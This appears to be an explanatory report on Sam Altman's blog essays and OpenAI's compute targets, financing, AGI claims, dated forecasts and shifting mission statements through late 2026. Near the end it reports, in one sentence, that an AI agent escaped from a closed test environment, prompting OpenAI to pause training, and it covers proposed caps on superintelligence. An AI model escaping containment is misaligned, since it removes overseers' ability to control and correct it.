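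The weekly rate is consistent with the internal goal of 250 gigawatts by the end of 2033. A factory producing a gigawatt a week would take a little under five years to produce 250 gigawatts, so it would have to reach that rate by about 2029. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to an investor memo described by Quartz (2026), slightly less than the "north of 2GW" that Altman had told staff to expect by the end of the year. To meet the 2033 goal, capacity would have to grow by more than 80% a year for eight years.

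Electricity may be harder to find than money. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) equated 250 gigawatts with a third of peak demand on the US grid, and judged it "infeasible" to build enough gas-fired plants in under a decade. Gardizy added that utilities are wary of building power stations they may not need, and that makers of gas and wind turbines would have to risk expanding.

OpenAI expected to end 2025 with revenue running at about $20 billion a year, or roughly $10 billion for each gigawatt of capacity it had. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and lasts five years, it also costs $10 billion a year, before electricity, salaries and research. This comparison is too harsh, because buildings outlast chips and some of OpenAI's capacity goes to research that may earn money later. Still, the data centers would barely pay for themselves at the 2025 price, while at $20 billion per gigawatt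 they would do so comfortably. The plan therefore depends heavily on the cost reduction Altman hoped for.

Analysts and academics responded mostly to the announced deals. Newsio's *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025) put these at 17 gigawatts, which Fengqi You, an energy-systems engineer at Cornell, told Fortune (2025) was like powering Switzerland and Portugal together. Others objected that the money Nvidia invested in OpenAI was returning to Nvidia through chip sales. New Street Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia's chips for every $10 Nvidia invested, according to *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*. Altman accepted part of the criticism. Newsio quoted him in Texas as saying, "People are worried. I totally get that." On the day of the post he said that he expected "booms and busts", as Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with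 five new AI data centers* (2025) reported. He had also told The Verge that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money". *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* set this remark beside analysts' fears that demand might not keep pace.

No market reaction can be traced to the blog post, because OpenAI had no listed shares and two bigger announcements came within about a day of it. Shares of Riot Platforms and IREN, bitcoin miners whose power supplies AI companies might want, rose about 13% on 24 September. *Bitcoin Miners Surge on Speculation of OpenAI-Driven Energy Demand* (2025) attributes the rise to the Stargate sites and does not mention Altman's post.

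### $1.4 trillion committed, and a goal that was not

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman distinguished OpenAI's goal from its contracts. He said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts at a cost of $1.4 trillion, or $47 billion per gigawatt. The total covered the deals already announced with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and others, according to the Axios report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). He said "we're not committed to this yet" about the gigawatt a week (*5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*), and he called both the factory and the $20 billion price aspirations. The next day he repeated on X that OpenAI would like to reach the goal, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*.

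This was clearer than the blog post, which used both "we want to create" and "let's go build". But "committed" was also imprecise. The total included the Nvidia deal, which had begun as a letter of intent with details still to be settled, and several other deals that depended on building in stages over many years.

In *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, Seetharaman (2025) noted that Altman did not explain how costs could halve and had given few details of how he would achieve his biggest ideas. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, was more sympathetic to Altman's reasoning, calling AI "a sport of kings" and saying Altman understood that OpenAI would have to be much larger to compete.

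### Who would pay

The financing news that Altman had promised for 2025 came out in pieces, and none of it appeared on his blog. On the livestream he said that OpenAI would eventually need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that selling shares to the public was its most likely path. Then, on 5 November, Friar suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee, or "backstop", could help to finance chips. The idea that taxpayers might cover OpenAI's bets drew immediate hostility, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Friar wrote the same evening that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one.

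In a long reply on X on 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. According to The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay*, he expected revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, against commitments of about $1.4 trillion "over the next 8 years", and pointed to business customers, consumer devices and robotics as sources of growth. He was forecasting income, not proposing a new way to raise money. The closest thing to his "interesting new ideas" was probably the series of deals in which suppliers such as Nvidia helped to fund OpenAI, their customer.

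In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That is less than half of Altman's $1.4 trillion, but the two figures measure different things. Altman's added up deals with partners over eight years, to about 2033, while the investors' figure projected OpenAI's spending only to 2030. Both could be right, because spending that began in 2026 and grew by 23% a year would total $600 billion after five years and $1.4 trillion after eight. OpenAI may also have scaled back, but comparing the two figures can't establish that.

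By July, OpenAI's projected compute spending to 2030 had reportedly risen from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. That same month, Stan reported a figure of $856 billion from an investor presentation, with a projected cash burn of $278 billion. Altman said in an interview that he had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to Podcast Alpha (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*.

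Friar's essay of 31 July, whose title echoes Altman's, is the closest thing to an official counterpart to "Abundant Intelligence". She made a similar argument that better AI brings more users, who bring more investment, which improves the AI. However, her stated objective was "not to build the most infrastructure" but to add capacity "against credible demand", and she gave no figure in gigawatts. Projects would advance when they met technical and commercial milestones. Product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships would all help to pay for them, though she did not say how much each would contribute.

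For anyone lending to OpenAI, Friar's text is the better guide because it explains how the company decides what to build. But the notes to Altman's summer 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best still describe his goal as "the plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week", which sounds firmer than his own wording in October.

An unnamed source cited by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* said OpenAI was still very short of compute in September. The company had contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, most of them still in development, and an eight-year, $138 billion agreement with Amazon. Nvidia's chief executive said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, said land, power and finished buildings would determine when the capacity arrived.

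The largest single project is in Pike County, Ohio. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the lease. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the campus could cost more than $500 billion, so a gigawatt still costs around $50 billion and the hoped-for fall to $20 billion has not happened. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that Nvidia is backing the first phase with up to $105 billion and that OpenAI's share of the site is up to 8 gigawatts. The first 800 megawatts, which Altman's factory would produce in less than six days, should be running by 2028.

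## Claims about AGI, dated forecasts and OpenAI's mission

Anyone can compare Altman's compute goal with the data centers OpenAI has built. His statements about AGI are harder to check, and he tended to mix different kinds of them. Near the end of "Reflections", his essay of 5 January 2025, three came within two paragraphs:

- OpenAI was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is a claim about what the company knew at the time.
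- The first AI agents "may" take up jobs during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". This is a forecast, and the year is now over.
- OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". This is mission framing, a description of what the company is trying to build. Later events can show whether OpenAI stuck to the aim, but not whether the aim was correct.

### "We know how to build AGI"

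At least four definitions of AGI were in use around OpenAI. The charter defined it in terms of economically valuable work. Altman gave two looser definitions. One was "generally smarter than humans", which VentureBeat (2025) treated as the company's own, and the other, in "Three Observations", was based on human-level work. The fourth was a financial definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Time reported that AGI there meant a system capable of earning the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, which was then $100 billion. Ars Technica's *Sam Altman says “we are now confident we know how to build AGI”* described a stricter test, in which the system must have already earned the money.

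"As we have traditionally understood it" probably refers to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which both Time and Ars Technica gave as the company's usual one. Altman was claiming to know how to build AGI, so a definition alone doesn't settle whether he was right. He was right if OpenAI can build such a system by developing the techniques it had in January 2025, without first needing a fundamentally new idea. People could argue for years about what counts as a new idea. The post also had no timeline, as VentureBeat pointed out, so another year without AGI doesn't refute it. In June 2026 OpenAI was still writing about AGI as something in the future.

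Altman was more specific in a Bloomberg interview published around the same time. He said AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, though he also called AGI "a very sloppy term".

The press disagreed about how to describe Altman's statement. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* called it an announcement and attributed the confidence to the company. Ars Technica called both the AGI sentence and the one about agents "predictions", though only the second is one. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, treated the statement as a "fresh pitch" in a long campaign to suggest that AGI was near.

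Time compared the claim with other views in the field. More than 2,700 AI researchers had collectively estimated a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the uncertainty was too high for "categorical declarations" about the prospects for AGI on existing hardware. He was not neutral, since Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived.

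Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes OpenAI, wrote a parody in which the company was "here for the glorious next rounds of funding". He argued in a newsletter, *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, that language models do well on problems like those in their training data but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. In one study, the scores of o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, fell by 30% on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition after small changes such as new variable names. Marcus also cited weak common sense and invented facts, and he doubted that o1's best results would carry over to fields where developers can't easily generate extra training data. He had seen no principled solution to any of these problems, but said new evidence could change his mind.

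The objection is relevant because it concerns whether OpenAI had a method at all. The part about mathematics has held up poorly. In 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and no system that depended on familiar variable names could have done that. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics is arguably one of the "semi-closed domains" where Marcus thought the new training methods might work. Proofs are therefore weaker evidence against his doubts about common sense and open-ended work.

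Two weeks after "Reflections", rumors were circulating that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that some fans had drawn this conclusion from teasers by OpenAI employees. On 20 January Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and he asked fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. This did not strictly contradict his blog, since a company can know how to build something before it has built it. But the essay had probably encouraged the expectations he was now trying to lower.

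### How the forecasts turned out

When Altman writes that something "may" happen or that "it is possible," the forecast can almost never be scored as wrong, because he has only said that the chance isn't zero. When he writes "will likely," he commits to better than even odds.

| Forecast | Post | Key wording | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | Reflections | "may" | Agents arrived; little sign of the effect on output in 2025 |
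| Systems that figure out novel insights in 2026 | The Gentle Singularity | "will likely" | Correct |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027 | The Gentle Singularity | "may" | Open |
| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" from September 2024 | The Intelligence Age | "it is possible" | Open |
| Anyone can command as much intellect as everyone had in 2025, by 2035 | Three Observations | "should" | Open |

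By June 2025 Altman was writing that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", but he no longer mentioned the part of his forecast about agents that concerned the output of companies. The closest thing to a measurement in that essay was a remark that scientists said AI had made them two or three times more productive. These were some individuals' reports about themselves, and they don't show that their employers produced more.

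OpenAI's experience suggests that the forecast was about a year early. Willison wrote that programming with agents "really took off" at the company in 2026, and reproduced an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of the median researcher's agent use. That cost stayed near zero through February 2026, then rose to about $50 by April and $150 by June. If the typical researcher at a company that makes agents hardly used them in 2025, few other companies can have changed much because of them. Still, Altman wrote only that the "first" agents "may" have this effect, and one or two early adopters would be enough to make him right.

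The forecast about novel insights did much better. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported the committee's complaint that earlier human work had not received proper credit. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts, whichever company's model produced it, because Altman's forecast was about AI systems in general. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that the Riemann proof had "sent the math world into disarray".

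On the October 2025 livestream, Altman said he expected "small new discoveries" by 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. If anything, he was too cautious, since the big discoveries in mathematics came two years early.

TechCrunch's report *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* (2025) treated the June forecast partly as a clue to OpenAI's plans, noting that his essays often hint at what the company is working on next. The livestream four months after the essay supported that reading. In it, OpenAI announced that it wanted an AI research "intern" by 2026, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a later system that would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little supervision. Altman was therefore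 forecasting something he was also directing people to build. He knew more about it than an outsider would, but he had more reason to sound optimistic. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and described the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform.

The forecast about robots will be hard to judge even at the end of 2027. Robots were already welding cars and vacuuming floors when he wrote it, so it was literally true at the time. He presumably meant robots that can do many kinds of tasks in ordinary surroundings. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined humanoid robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, but he gave no date for that.

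The other forecasts have later deadlines. If "few thousand days" means 2,000 to 3,000 days from September 2024, the period ends between March 2030 and December 2032. Fortune mistakenly attributed the phrase to "Reflections", which would make both dates more than three months later. It may never be possible to judge the 2035 forecast clearly, because there is no unit for measuring the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025, and "should" could express a hope or an expectation.

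Altman also made claims about the present that were at least as vague. "The Gentle Singularity" opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on a podcast eighteen months later, Altman said people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Neither remark describes an event that anyone could look for, though the two fit together as a metaphor. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can get back out, and the singularity lies at the black hole's center.

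### OpenAI's mission, on the blog and on openai.com

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that OpenAI was "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". This was a much stronger claim than his January remark that it was beginning to turn towards superintelligence. Time wrote that month that OpenAI used to describe its mission as building AGI, and that its position might have shifted.

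Blog posts like these can help date a change in strategy. *Narrative power in the AI era*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, argued that AI companies had begun talking about superintelligence to aim higher once human-level performance no longer seemed far off. It said that Meta made the shift concrete with its superintelligence lab in June 2025 and that OpenAI "followed quickly" with Altman's essay. But Altman had announced OpenAI's turn to superintelligence on his blog five months earlier.

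Altman also meant the essay to reassure readers, and he expected that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for sharing his thinking but objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that he was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman did write that the industry needed to first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then make access to superintelligence cheap and widespread. He didn't discuss what OpenAI would do if it could not solve alignment.

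In 2026 Altman signed three texts about OpenAI's purpose that appeared on the company's site. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI's public policy agenda repeats these as the "five core principles" that guide its work. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* compared *Our principles* with "The Gentle Singularity" and found that the language had "softened significantly". *Our principles* mentioned AGI, once the whole point of the company, only in passing.

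TechRadar was right about the tone but less so about AGI. The blog passage it quoted was about superintelligence, the word Altman had mostly dropped. "The Gentle Singularity" uses "superintelligence" five times and "AGI" once, while "Our principles" uses "superintelligence" once and "AGI" twice. TechRadar also thought the principles were flexible enough to give OpenAI more room for maneuver. Altman acknowledged some of that flexibility, writing that OpenAI might at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, a commitment outsiders can at least hold the company to.

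The second text, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published on 8 June, made the change of emphasis clearer. Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had first focused on research, then become a product company, and was now entering a third phase. Advanced capability was now "only part of the job", they wrote, and the "bigger task" was to turn it into tools that people could use. They set three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The plan uses "AGI" six times and never uses "superintelligence". It also includes a dated forecast of the kind Altman used to put on his blog, that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

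Neither text explains why Altman published it on openai.com. He was still using his blog in April 2026, when he posted a response to a critical New Yorker profile and an attack on his home, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*.

The vocabulary changed again later in the year. When OpenAI published two pieces on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better versions of itself, Willison joked, "I think it's their new AGI". OpenAI then returned to the term "superintelligence" in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The byline is "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI" (Brockman is OpenAI's president), so the piece clearly speaks for the company. In June 2025, Altman had written that "we are about to find out" how far AI might go beyond human intelligence.

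According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

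Perplexity has an advantage over the definitions of AGI, because two people who run the same test on the same model will get the same number. OpenAI called it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but it measures only how well a model predicts text. Labs would also have to agree on which texts to use and how to compare models that split them into tokens differently.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. They called this a commitment that every leading lab should be willing to make. But Constantin noted that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Until someone settles those points, outsiders will struggle to tell whether OpenAI is keeping the commitment. OpenAI's statement that it paused training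 and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, is better evidence that it is serious.

Landymore was unimpressed to hear such worries from the head of one of the biggest AI labs, and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." On the podcast a week later, Altman described himself as a natural accelerationist who had regretfully come to support a cap. He said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.
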